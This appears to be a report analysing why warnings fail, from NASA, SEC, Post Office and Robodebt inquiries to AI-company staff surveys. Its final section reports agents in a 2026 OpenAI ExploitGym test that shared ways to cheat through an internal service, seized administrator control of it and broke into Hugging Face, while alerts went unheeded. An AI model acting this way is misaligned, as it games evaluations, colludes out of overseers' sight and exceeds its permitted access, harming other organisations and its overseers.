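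Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many lives the transfers saved, though NHS England calls them "potentially life-saving". Ward staff might have moved many of the same patients an hour or a day later without the call. If they would have moved 80% of the 574 in time anyway, about 115 of the timely transfers depended on the call; if only 20%, about 459 did. The totals also leave out worried relatives who never called and patients whom the reviewing team wrongly judged to be safe.

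Comparing death rates before and after the scheme would not show whether it worked, since hospitals change in other ways over time. In the MERIT trial, outcomes improved even in hospitals without the new emergency teams. The scheme expanded gradually, so researchers could make a better comparison by checking whether late admissions to intensive care fell at the early sites before they fell at sites that joined in August 2025 or later. The early sites may have been keener or better organised, so choosing starting dates by lottery would have given a more reliable answer at little extra cost.

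### Contesting a decision at a nuclear regulator

A poster from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, describes two kinds of formal objection. A non-concurrence is an objection to a position that staff are still reviewing. A differing professional opinion, which employees and contractors can file, challenges an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy matter.

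Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC*, by an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, gives the example of an inspector who disagrees with a colleague's inspection report. If she had no part in the report, she can't refuse to concur with it, but she can file a differing professional opinion. An employee who objected to a draft and was unhappy with the response can do the same. The process then has four main steps:

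1. The employee sets out the disagreement in writing.
2. A panel of at least three people examines it. The employee can nominate one of them.
3. The panel reports its findings to a senior manager, who makes the decision.
4. The employee can appeal.

*NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a 2017 case in which staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed the agency's approval of requests from a plant's owner. A panel reported on 5 June, a manager decided on 28 June, and the agency published the objections, the report and the decision on 21 July. Outsiders could then check whether the manager had answered the panel's findings, which they can't do when a company handles a complaint in private.

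The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the employee who files nominates only one member of a panel of three or more, so the panel can never have a sympathetic majority. But a panel chosen mostly by the employee would not be impartial either. The choice of decision-maker seems a more serious problem. In the 2017 case, the decision-maker was the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which handles reactor licences. He had the authority to reverse the approval and also a reason to defend his office's work. A manager from another office would have less of a stake in the decision, but might know less about reactors.

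A revised directive, NRC (2023), allowed deputy office directors and deputy regional administrators to make these decisions, introduced a rapid resolution process and updated the agency's timeliness targets. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, still recommended that the NRC deal with differing opinions faster and create "off-ramps" so that employees and managers could resolve some of them without escalation. Off-ramps could save months of work on a misunderstanding, but they could also give managers more opportunities to persuade employees to drop awkward objections before anyone writes them down.

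We know much less about how often these objections change the outcome than about how the process works. The files needed for a count exist. An NRC review panel went through cases submitted since 1994, and the agency's inspector general audited the process in 2000 in *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*. But a count would require difficult judgements. If a manager keeps a licence approval but corrects the safety analysis behind it, one reader might call this a success for the employee and another a failure. A low rate of reversals could also mean that managers are stubborn or that most of the original decisions were right. To find out which, independent engineers could reassess a sample of old cases without knowing how they ended.

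Staff who file objections have described fairly bleak consequences. Renee Pedersen, who used to manage both kinds of objection, wrote a study of reprisal at the agency that included surveys of employees who had used the differing opinion process. According to Utility Dive, all the 2016 respondents felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. The process has few users, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. An employee also can't be certain why someone else got a promotion. Even with these limits, such uniform responses are a bad result for a process meant to encourage dissent.

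Employees who have never filed an objection also seem reluctant to file one. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that only 15% of the agency's workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and that 13% of workers in 2015 felt unable to disclose a suspected violation of law for fear of reprisal. If both figures are right, most of those unwilling to use the process did not say that fear would stop them from disclosing a violation. Some may prefer to talk to a manager first, and others may expect a panel to change nothing. But the two questions differ, and a person who would disclose a violation might still avoid a long technical dispute with her boss.

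### Why federal employees stayed silent

The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from federal employees and studies the civil service, has asked those employees why they do not report misconduct. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compared surveys from 1980 and 1983. According to a later summary by GAO, the congressional auditor, 69% of employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 had not reported it. Their most common reason, given by 53%, was that nothing would be done to correct the problem. Fear of reprisal was a less common reason, although it had grown since 1980.

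Of every 100 employees who knew of misconduct, 31 reported it, and about 37 of the other 69 gave futility as a reason for not reporting it. If all 37 had spoken up once they trusted the channel, the number of people reporting would have more than doubled, to 68. That is an upper limit, because some of the 37 may also have had other reasons that a working channel would not have removed.

A survey can't easily separate futility from fear, as the model of the decision to report shows. With a 0.1 chance of action, a value of 10 and a cost of 2, as in the earlier example, an employee with no attachment to reporting stays silent. She would report if the chance of action rose above 0.2 or if the cost fell below 1, so she could truthfully say either that nothing would be done or that she feared the consequences. Her agency can't learn from her answer which change would be cheaper or more effective.

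People may also give a reason for not reporting that isn't the real one. Even in an anonymous survey, it is easier to blame management by saying "Nothing would have been done" than to admit "I didn't want to get my friend into trouble." An employee who hesitated for a month and then forgot about the matter may later decide that she had expected no response. A better test would change the channel in some offices but not others. If people kept quiet because they expected no response, reporting should increase once they see managers act on complaints, even if their protection from reprisal stays the same.

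The MSPB's records of what people did can be used to partly check what they said. Among people who reported in the same agencies, the share who did so anonymously rose from about 24% in 1980 to 41% in 1983. The MSPB connected this rise with the growing fear of reprisal, which seems reasonable, because anonymity does nothing to make managers act. If anonymous reports are less effective, as Near and Miceli proposed, fear can also make reporting more futile by leading people to report anonymously. The MSPB's team also assumed that anonymous reporters suffered no reprisals, so its figures would miss reprisals by managers who correctly guessed who had complained.

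Congress strengthened the legal protection of federal whistleblowers in 1989. In its next survey, the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) found that more of the employees who observed illegal or wasteful activities were willing to report them, and that slightly more people said they had suffered reprisals or threats. Both can increase together because when more people report, more managers have someone to punish, even if managers are no more vindictive than before. The survey can't show whether the law caused either change.

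MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle*, which compared surveys from 1992 and 2010, gives some evidence that futility matters. Employees were more likely to tell management about wrongdoing if they believed that it wanted to know and would address their concerns. But an employee who likes her manager may both report more and rate the manager more highly, whatever happens to the reports. Fear of reprisal also persisted. According to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' retaliation complaints, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report perceived threats, reprisals or both.

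The Whistleblowers Blog reported that 14.3% of about 14,000 employees surveyed in 2016 perceived reprisal for whistleblowing, up from 8.1% in 2010. These percentages are lower than a third because they cover employees in general, most of whom had never reported anything. The federal surveys suggest that protecting people who report is necessary but would not address the most common reason for silence given in 1983.

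### What AI company staff know and expect

AI companies have fewer employees than the federal government and much less research on them. AIWI has interviewed current and former staff and contractors at leading companies and run an anonymous survey. Nathan Labenz, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, summarised the survey in an episode with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

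- Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy.
- About half were not confident that they could tell whether something they observed was a serious cause for concern.
- None were confident that regulators would understand their concerns and be able to act on them.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

If these answers are typical, reports could fail at several steps. An engineer who sees an odd test result may not know whether it matters or where to send it, and may expect nothing from a regulator if the company ignores her. AIWI's Third Opinion service addresses the first problem by letting insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An expert can tell the engineer that her concern is justified, but has no power to stop the project.

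Labenz gave these results as percentages, without the number of people who answered. Koch mentioned 170 governance researchers and some insiders, but he was describing AIWI's earlier conversations, not the survey. The sample size matters a lot for a figure such as "none". If 26% of all staff trusted regulators, a random sample of ten people would still include nobody who did about one time in 20. A random sample of 100 would include nobody about as often if only 3% of all staff trusted them. These calculations assume a random sample, but people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. Labenz has also donated to AIWI and helped it raise money, so he is not an independent judge of its findings.

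We can learn more from the respondents' comments about how mistrust works than from the percentages about how common it is. On its campaign page, AIWI quotes one respondent who was not well informed about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone had taken a training course on internal whistleblowing. Employees at such a company would have to reveal their interest in reporting to find out how it works.

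Publishing the policy would remove that problem, since anyone could read it at home. When AIWI launched its campaign for publication in 2025, only OpenAI among the six companies it rated had published its policy, and none published the outcomes of reports. Staff would learn more from outcomes than from the policy, because a company can have a well-written policy and a manager who ignores every complaint. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The statistics AIWI wants include what companies corrected, how many reports were anonymous, and how many whistleblowers later left. An employee could use them to estimate her chance of success instead of guessing from rumours.

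*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry, named by 42%, and fear of losing equity or vesting (shares that employees earn by staying with the company), named by 40%.

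The headline figure doesn't show that 82% hid a danger. An accuracy concern may be only a doubt about a number on a sales slide, and someone who kept quiet in the meeting may have emailed the project leader afterwards. The question also asked only about staying silent because speaking up felt risky, so someone who stayed silent because she thought nobody would listen might have answered no. The results therefore can't show whether fear matters more than futility among AI workers, and we can't compare them with the MSPB's 53%. The survey can support estimates about the leading AI laboratories only if its respondents were a fair sample of the people who work there.

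Fear of losing equity may still deter employees from reporting, even where the law forbids dismissing them for it. An employee with $500,000 of shares due next year who sees a 5% risk of losing them faces an expected loss of $25,000. A safety engineer at a bus company would rarely have so much at stake. Researchers at the University of Manchester have studied what stops AI engineers from acting on ethical concerns and plan to test their findings in a larger survey, which may give firmer estimates of how much such pressures matter.

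AIWI is running a second survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. AIWI invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to take part, and promises to publish a report. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits partly through "verified entry points", asks about details that only insiders should know, and looks for contradictory answers.

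These checks can make it more likely that the answers come from real employees, but they can't make the sample representative. They also conflict with the promise of anonymity. The survey page says that AIWI collects no metadata, but it also says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Cautious engineers who notice this may leave without answering, and they may be the kind of people whose silence the survey is meant to explain.

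## Official inquiries into warnings that changed nothing

An employee who reports a problem and sees no change seldom learns what happened to the report. Official inquiries can often find out, because they can obtain emails and question the managers who received them. Four inquiries examined the loss of a space shuttle, an investment fraud, a faulty accounting system and an unlawful debt scheme. In each case, people raised the problem while much of the harm could still have been prevented.

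### Photographs of Columbia's wing

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot air entered through the damage and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts aboard.

NASA engineers who studied film of the launch saw the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three requests for photographs of the wing in orbit, which NASA could seek from the US Defense Department:

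- On 17 January, the chairman of the film group asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager.
- On 21 January, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance telephoned Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager.
- Later that day, Rodney Rocha, who jointly led the engineers assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own engineering department. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote.

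Rocha's team wanted photographs because its calculations were unreliable. A computer model called Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. But engineers had tested Crater only with fragments of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that hit the shuttle measured about 1,200. Crater usually overestimated the damage from small fragments, so the team assumed it had overestimated this damage too.

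By the morning of 22 January, Hale and Austin had both contacted the Defense Department, and military staff had begun looking for suitable cameras. Austin told Linda Ham, chair of the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they knew of none. NASA withdrew the request about 90 minutes after making it.

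Ham had not asked the engineers who were assessing the damage, and she later said she didn't know they wanted photographs. Her decision therefore differs from the deaf effect, in which a manager hears a warning and carries on. The engineers thought she had rejected their request. They heard that only a "mandatory need" would change the decision, but when investigators later asked what the term meant, most of them shrugged. They also needed the photographs themselves as evidence that photographs were necessary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the demand that engineers prove the flight was unsafe, which reversed the usual rule that they must show it is safe.

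Several people could have pushed harder. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but didn't send it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The next day, a colleague from mission operations offered to pursue the request for him, and he declined. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, heard about the possible request and left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

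Ham had the authority to seek photographs, and NASA's leaders could have delayed the landing, but nobody with that authority considered in time why the engineers wanted the pictures. NASA later calculated that the crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February and that a second shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready to fetch them by 10 February. A rescue would have required managers to know about the damage before 22 January. The request of 17 January left time to find out, but the two made on 21 January left almost none.

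Before an earlier flight, a formal NASA review had classed foam strikes as an acceptable risk. Anyone who argued that foam endangered Columbia also had to argue that the review had been wrong, and many of the people listening had taken part in it. Ham privately called the review's reasoning "lousy", but she was mostly concerned about what it meant for the next launch, due in about a month. Nobody outside the shuttle programme had a duty to reopen the question.

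The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, budget, technical requirements and the waivers that let a shuttle fly without meeting them. It also paid for much of the safety staff's work. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but raised no objections. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected something better than the "silent safety" system that an earlier commission found after the loss of Challenger in 1986.

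The board therefore recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and separately verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick in Flight International.

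Such an authority could judge a concern about foam without worrying about its own launch date. It might also be too cautious, because it would bear none of the consequences of a delay. And it might not have saved Columbia, because on 24 January the engineers reported that their analysis, despite its large uncertainties, did not show a threat to the flight. An authority that accepted this summary would have let the shuttle land.

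The board also recommended that NASA arrange photographs of every shuttle in orbit as standard procedure. This more modest recommendation might have helped more, because engineers would get their pictures without having to find the right manager or prove that something was wrong.

### Complaints about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones while claiming to earn steady profits from shares and options. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, tried to reproduce those profits for his employer and concluded that they were impossible. One of his arguments was that the market had too few options for the strategy Madoff described.

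The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment firms and can inspect their records, demand documents and ask a court to freeze their assets. It received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, or eight counting each version of Markopolos's complaint separately, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). The table shows what happened to the main warnings.

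| Date | Source of the warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Investors in another firm, which had placed their money with Madoff | The SEC acted against the other firm and did not examine Madoff's trading |
| May 2000 | Markopolos | An official in Boston did not pursue it |
| March 2001 | Markopolos | The New York office declined it a day after receiving it |
| 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Staff in Washington examined Madoff's firm, mainly in 2004 |
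| 2004 | Emails that examiners found at another investment firm | Staff in New York examined Madoff's firm, mainly in 2005 |
| October 2005 | Markopolos, now listing about 30 warning signs | The New York office investigated and did not find the fraud |

Madoff's clients finally learned the truth in December 2008, when he confessed. A judge later sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

Several of these complaints reached people who could have stopped the fraud, some of whom spent months looking into it. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that the SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, none of them thorough or competent. Staff accepted confusing and inconsistent answers from Madoff, and some junior staff didn't understand options trading or Ponzi schemes. In an interview transcript published by the SEC, a member of the team that handled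 the 2005 complaint said they had "never" worked on a Ponzi scheme before.

Checking Madoff's holdings at the central depository would probably have exposed him. American firms hold most of their shares through the depository, which records how much each firm owns. On one day in January 2005, a single fund believed Madoff was holding about $2.5 billion of large American companies' shares for it. The depository's records show that his firm held less than $18 million of such shares for all its clients. In 2006, Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the depository and expected them to catch him within days, but they never obtained the records.

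The inspector general hired a team of consultants to find out why the examiners had missed the fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes failures at almost every stage:

- The examinations office had no formal procedure for handling tips, and it took unreasonably long to start work on credible ones.
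- The teams lacked people with the expertise to recognise fraud.
- The Washington and New York offices did not share information properly.
- Examiners did not check Madoff's claimed trades with anyone independent of him.
- One team thought it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested with Madoff.
- Staff closed the examinations with important questions unresolved.

Staff learned from Madoff himself that the two offices' examinations overlapped. A similar problem affected Markopolos's 2005 complaint. Mike Garrity, an official in Boston, took it seriously but passed it to the New York office because Madoff's firm was there. The New York staff were more sceptical of Markopolos, who was neither Madoff's employee nor his investor, while Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. This fits Near and Miceli's proposition that a report is less likely to succeed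 when the wrongdoer has more credibility than the person reporting him.

Markopolos complained to the SEC about Madoff three times in five years. The SEC had the power to stop Madoff but did not review the complaints competently in time. It could also have reopened its earlier examinations whenever a better complaint arrived, but it had no reliable way of connecting one complaint with the next. The SEC Office of Inspector General found no evidence that a financial or personal connection to Madoff had influenced the staff's work.

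The examinations office accepted all 37 of the consultants' recommendations. These included assessing every tip within 30 days, beginning any resulting examination within 60, and having a senior official from outside the team review the examination plan. Examiners were also to verify a sample of trades with an independent third party, and half the staff were to gain a professional qualification within three years. The deadlines would have dealt with the delays, but they would not have stopped examiners from taking a suspect's word for everything. The independent check on trades seems more valuable because it can expose a lie even when the examiner believes it.

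### The Post Office and its computer

British sub-postmasters are self-employed and run local Post Office branches, often alongside a shop. From 1999, the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually told the sub-postmaster to pay the difference.

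A sub-postmaster who thought Horizon was wrong could call a helpline, but its staff often couldn't find the cause of a shortfall. He could not see all the records, and from 2005 he had no way to mark a shortfall as disputed in the system when he completed his accounts. If he refused to complete them, he could not continue trading normally. Some sub-postmasters covered shortfalls from their savings. Others entered false figures to keep their branches open, which gave the Post Office grounds to accuse them of false accounting.

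When a sub-postmaster's accounts showed a shortfall, the Post Office claimed the money, investigated and, in England and Wales, could prosecute the sub-postmaster itself. Hurwicz's question about who guards the guards applies here, because the Post Office also received the sub-postmasters' complaints and would lose money and credibility if it accepted them.

Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington. Horizon showed repeated shortfalls there in 2004, and he rang the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. Castleton couldn't afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the judge decided that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. He ordered Castleton to pay the debt and about £321,000 towards the Post Office's legal costs, which bankrupted him.

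A change in the rules of evidence made Horizon still harder to challenge in criminal courts. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, argued that it was impractical and did little to detect errors. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

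This presumption can be reasonable when both sides can inspect the computer or when an error would be obvious, but neither was true for sub-postmasters. Fujitsu held the error logs, and the Post Office decided what to search for and disclose. A defendant needed technical records to show why the court should question the technical records, just as the engineers needed photographs to justify taking them.

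The Post Office and Fujitsu knew about some faults in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system. In 2010, their staff discussed a bug that had caused discrepancies at about 60 branches. The meeting notes record a concern that telling branches could affect legal cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. That autumn, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey who blamed Horizon for money missing from her branch, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

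In July 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office soon stopped bringing prosecutions that depended on Horizon, but the existing convictions stood. Only a court or Parliament could overturn them, and most of those convicted did not know about Clarke's advice. In 2020, the Post Office disclosed it to those appealing against their convictions.

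Meanwhile, Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster in Wales, and about 550 others had sued the Post Office. Suing together let them share the cost of experts and demand documents that no single defendant had obtained. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster knowing.

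The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants with only about £12 million. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. Three years later, Parliament cancelled hundreds more through a special law so that people didn't have to appeal one by one. Many sub-postmasters had lost their papers or no longer trusted the courts, and some had died. Judges and lawyers worried about the precedent, because Parliament had rarely, if ever, overruled criminal courts on this scale.

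A public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. At least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of what happened to them. The volume covered the effects on victims and their compensation, and Williams left the fuller account of who was responsible for a later volume.

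In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat records produced by software, including how to test complicated systems without requiring the same proof for every text message and digital photograph. The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computing specialists had already suggested a narrower duty, under which the party relying on a system would disclose its known errors, security failures and audit records. If the courts had enforced such a duty in 2010, Misra's lawyers could have asked about the bug at 60 branches, although somebody would still have had to make sure that the Post Office's disclosure was complete.

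### Averaged income and the Robodebt scheme

In Australia, the fault was in the government's method, not in a computer system as with Horizon. Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits, calculated many people's entitlement each fortnight from what they had earned in that period. From 2015, a programme later known as Robodebt compared those payments with annual income figures from the tax office. If the totals did not match and the person didn't supply enough further information, Centrelink often divided the annual income evenly between fortnights.

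Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she received A$500 a fortnight in benefits. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging would spread her income over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It would therefore reduce her entitlement in each fortnight of the second half by

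0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450.

Over 13 fortnights, the government would claim that she owed A$5,850, even though she owed nothing because she had no income while receiving benefits. People with steady earnings might get a roughly correct result, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

Before Robodebt, staff often asked employers for payslips when someone's records did not match. The new scheme moved much of this work to the person accused of owing money, who might need payslips from several years earlier. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the change was producing false debts. In early 2017 she wrote directly to Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink. Taylor explained in detail how the process went wrong because she thought Campbell would want to know.

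Campbell could have suspended averaging or asked for independent legal advice. She passed the matter to other officials instead, and the scheme continued. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission into the scheme. In her 2023 report, Holmes praised Taylor and found that Campbell had done nothing of substance when she received information that exposed averaging as unlawful.

Government lawyers had identified the problem before Taylor did. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to ministers the following year did not mention this advice. In 2018, a private law firm advised the department in a draft that the method could not support the debts. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised, so an official who asked whether the firm had given final advice could truthfully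 be told that it hadn't.

People could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many of them won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, began to rule that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. Such a ruling had the power to reopen the government's decision, but only for the person who had appealed. There were several reasons why the scheme survived:

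- Rulings at the tribunal's first level did not bind officials in other cases.
- The tribunal didn't normally publish them, so people with similar debts could not easily find them.
- The government did not appeal against Carney's rulings, which could have led to a public decision at a higher level.
- No one outside the departments had both the duty to look for a pattern and the authority to stop the scheme.

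If 2% of 400,000 people had appealed and all had won, 392,000 debts would have remained. Most people never appealed, and some paid because they assumed the government's calculation was correct.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, could have drawn attention to the pattern. He examined the scheme in 2017 but did not decide whether it was lawful. Holmes found that officials had tried to mislead his office and obstruct its work.

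Madeleine Masterton challenged the averaging method in court in early 2019, and the government cancelled her debt before a judge could rule. Deanna Amato brought another case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt it had calculated for her by averaging was unlawful. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month. By then, it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

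In 2021, the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million after lawyers used the Royal Commission's evidence to pursue further claims. The settlements corrected many of the debts, but by then people had spent years trying to pay money they didn't owe.

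Holmes recommended that the department keep a record of tribunal decisions that raised important legal questions, and that the tribunal publish significant first-level rulings. She also wanted the government to restore a council that had monitored the whole system of administrative appeals. The government did so in October 2024, when a new tribunal replaced the old one. Publication would have helped lawyers and journalists see what Carney had found, but a department willing to ignore repeated defeats might have ignored published ones too. A rule that automatically paused a method after a set number of similar losses would be harder to ignore, although it could also halt lawful programmes while the courts settled a difficult point.

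### Judging warnings after a disaster

Inquiries usually start with a disaster and look back for warnings. They seldom examine a shuttle that landed safely after managers dismissed a concern, or a fraud that never grew because an inspector listened to the first complaint. The table uses invented figures to show what managers at a large organisation might do with 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are correct.

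| | Correct warnings | Mistaken warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Managers act | 40 | 160 |
| Managers do not act | 10 | 790 |

An inquiry would probably study the ten correct warnings that managers ignored, so it would see only cases in which the monitor was right and the manager failed. Yet these managers acted on 80% of the correct warnings, and almost 99% of the warnings they ignored were mistaken. Acting on every warning would have prevented ten more disasters but caused 790 more needless interruptions. An inquiry couldn't determine from its files whether preventing those disasters would justify the interruptions.

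Hindsight also makes the decisive clue easier to pick out. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about 10% of the shuttle flights for which there was visible evidence, and each of those earlier shuttles had survived, so Ham's confidence, though wrong, had some basis. The engineers who wanted photographs did not predict that Columbia would break up either. On 26 January, Rocha accepted that the damage posed no threat to the flight, and colleagues who met the next day agreed.

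NASA's decision to refuse photographs of Columbia's wing looks poor even when judged only on what NASA knew at the time, and it would look just as poor if the wing had turned out to be intact. The engineers had a reason to doubt their calculations, and taking a photograph would have used some of the time meant for experiments on board. Nobody had found out how good the pictures would be or what other drawbacks taking them would have.

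Meaghan Cheung supervised work on the SEC's 2005 investigation. Her lawyers made a similar point about hindsight in Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, noting that Madoff had deceived experienced investors, market professionals and other investigators for many years. This is a fair defence against the claim that anyone competent would have seen through him in conversation, but a weaker defence of the failure to verify his trades, because investigators don't need to suspect a particular fraud to compare a firm's claims with someone else's records. The consultants who later repeated parts of the examinations knew which records to look for, so they had an easier task than Cheung's team.

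Hindsight is less of a problem for Robodebt, because officials had legal advice before the scheme began and a payslip could show that a particular debt was false. Selection is still a problem, because the Royal Commission could not count the unlawful schemes that other departments had dropped after a lawyer's first memo. Inquiries can therefore explain how a complaint failed in one organisation, but they cannot show how often complaints fail.

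In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and Bryan O'Connor, the safety official who had left the request for photographs to shuttle managers in 2003, formally opposed the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not try to block him, partly because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely in July, but the outcome of one flight can't prove whether Griffin was right to accept the risk.

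## AI company incidents in 2026

Most of the public evidence about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from company reports, anonymous employees, a parliamentary hearing and lawsuits, not from full official inquiries. These sources often show when a warning arrived but seldom show why it changed nothing. There are three possible explanations:

- The people who had the warning lacked the authority to stop the activity.
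- Someone with authority considered the warning and wrongly let the activity continue.
- The warning, or the part of it that mattered, never reached anyone with authority.

A company that misunderstands why no one acted on an alarm may also choose the wrong remedy. Giving every researcher an emergency stop does little if they all think the alarm is harmless, nor does it help much to alert the chief executive faster if she already knows.

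### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many of them used an internal OpenAI service as an improvised message board to share ways to cheat on the test.

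OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The table gives its account of what staff saw and did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
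| 5 July | After the internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
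| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The internal team's observation came more than six weeks before the intrusion, and the June alert two weeks before. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

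When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, neither company seems to have realised that both were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies matched this evidence only on 20 July. As an outsider, Hugging Face could see the damage clearly but not its cause, while OpenAI had a view of its agents but did not yet know whom they had harmed.

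The response on 19 July was much faster than the earlier ones, but even a same-day review can be too late when agents work quickly. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in a service that holds OpenAI's own passwords and keys.

### Authority, judgement or missing information

The decision of 27 June looks most like a mistake of judgement. The responders had already worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The test did not require agents in separate environments to talk to one another, and their messages were a sign that the separation had failed. The responders may have had an innocent explanation in mind, because agents taking a hacking test will set off alarms designed to catch hackers, but this would not account for the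 messages.

A lack of authority may also have contributed. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff "advised" that there was no need to stop, but does not say whom they advised or whether they could have stopped the run themselves. Responders took a whole service offline on 5 July and halted the runs on 19 July, so they could act when they thought a problem was serious enough. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end such activity, which suggests that this was not clear enough in June.

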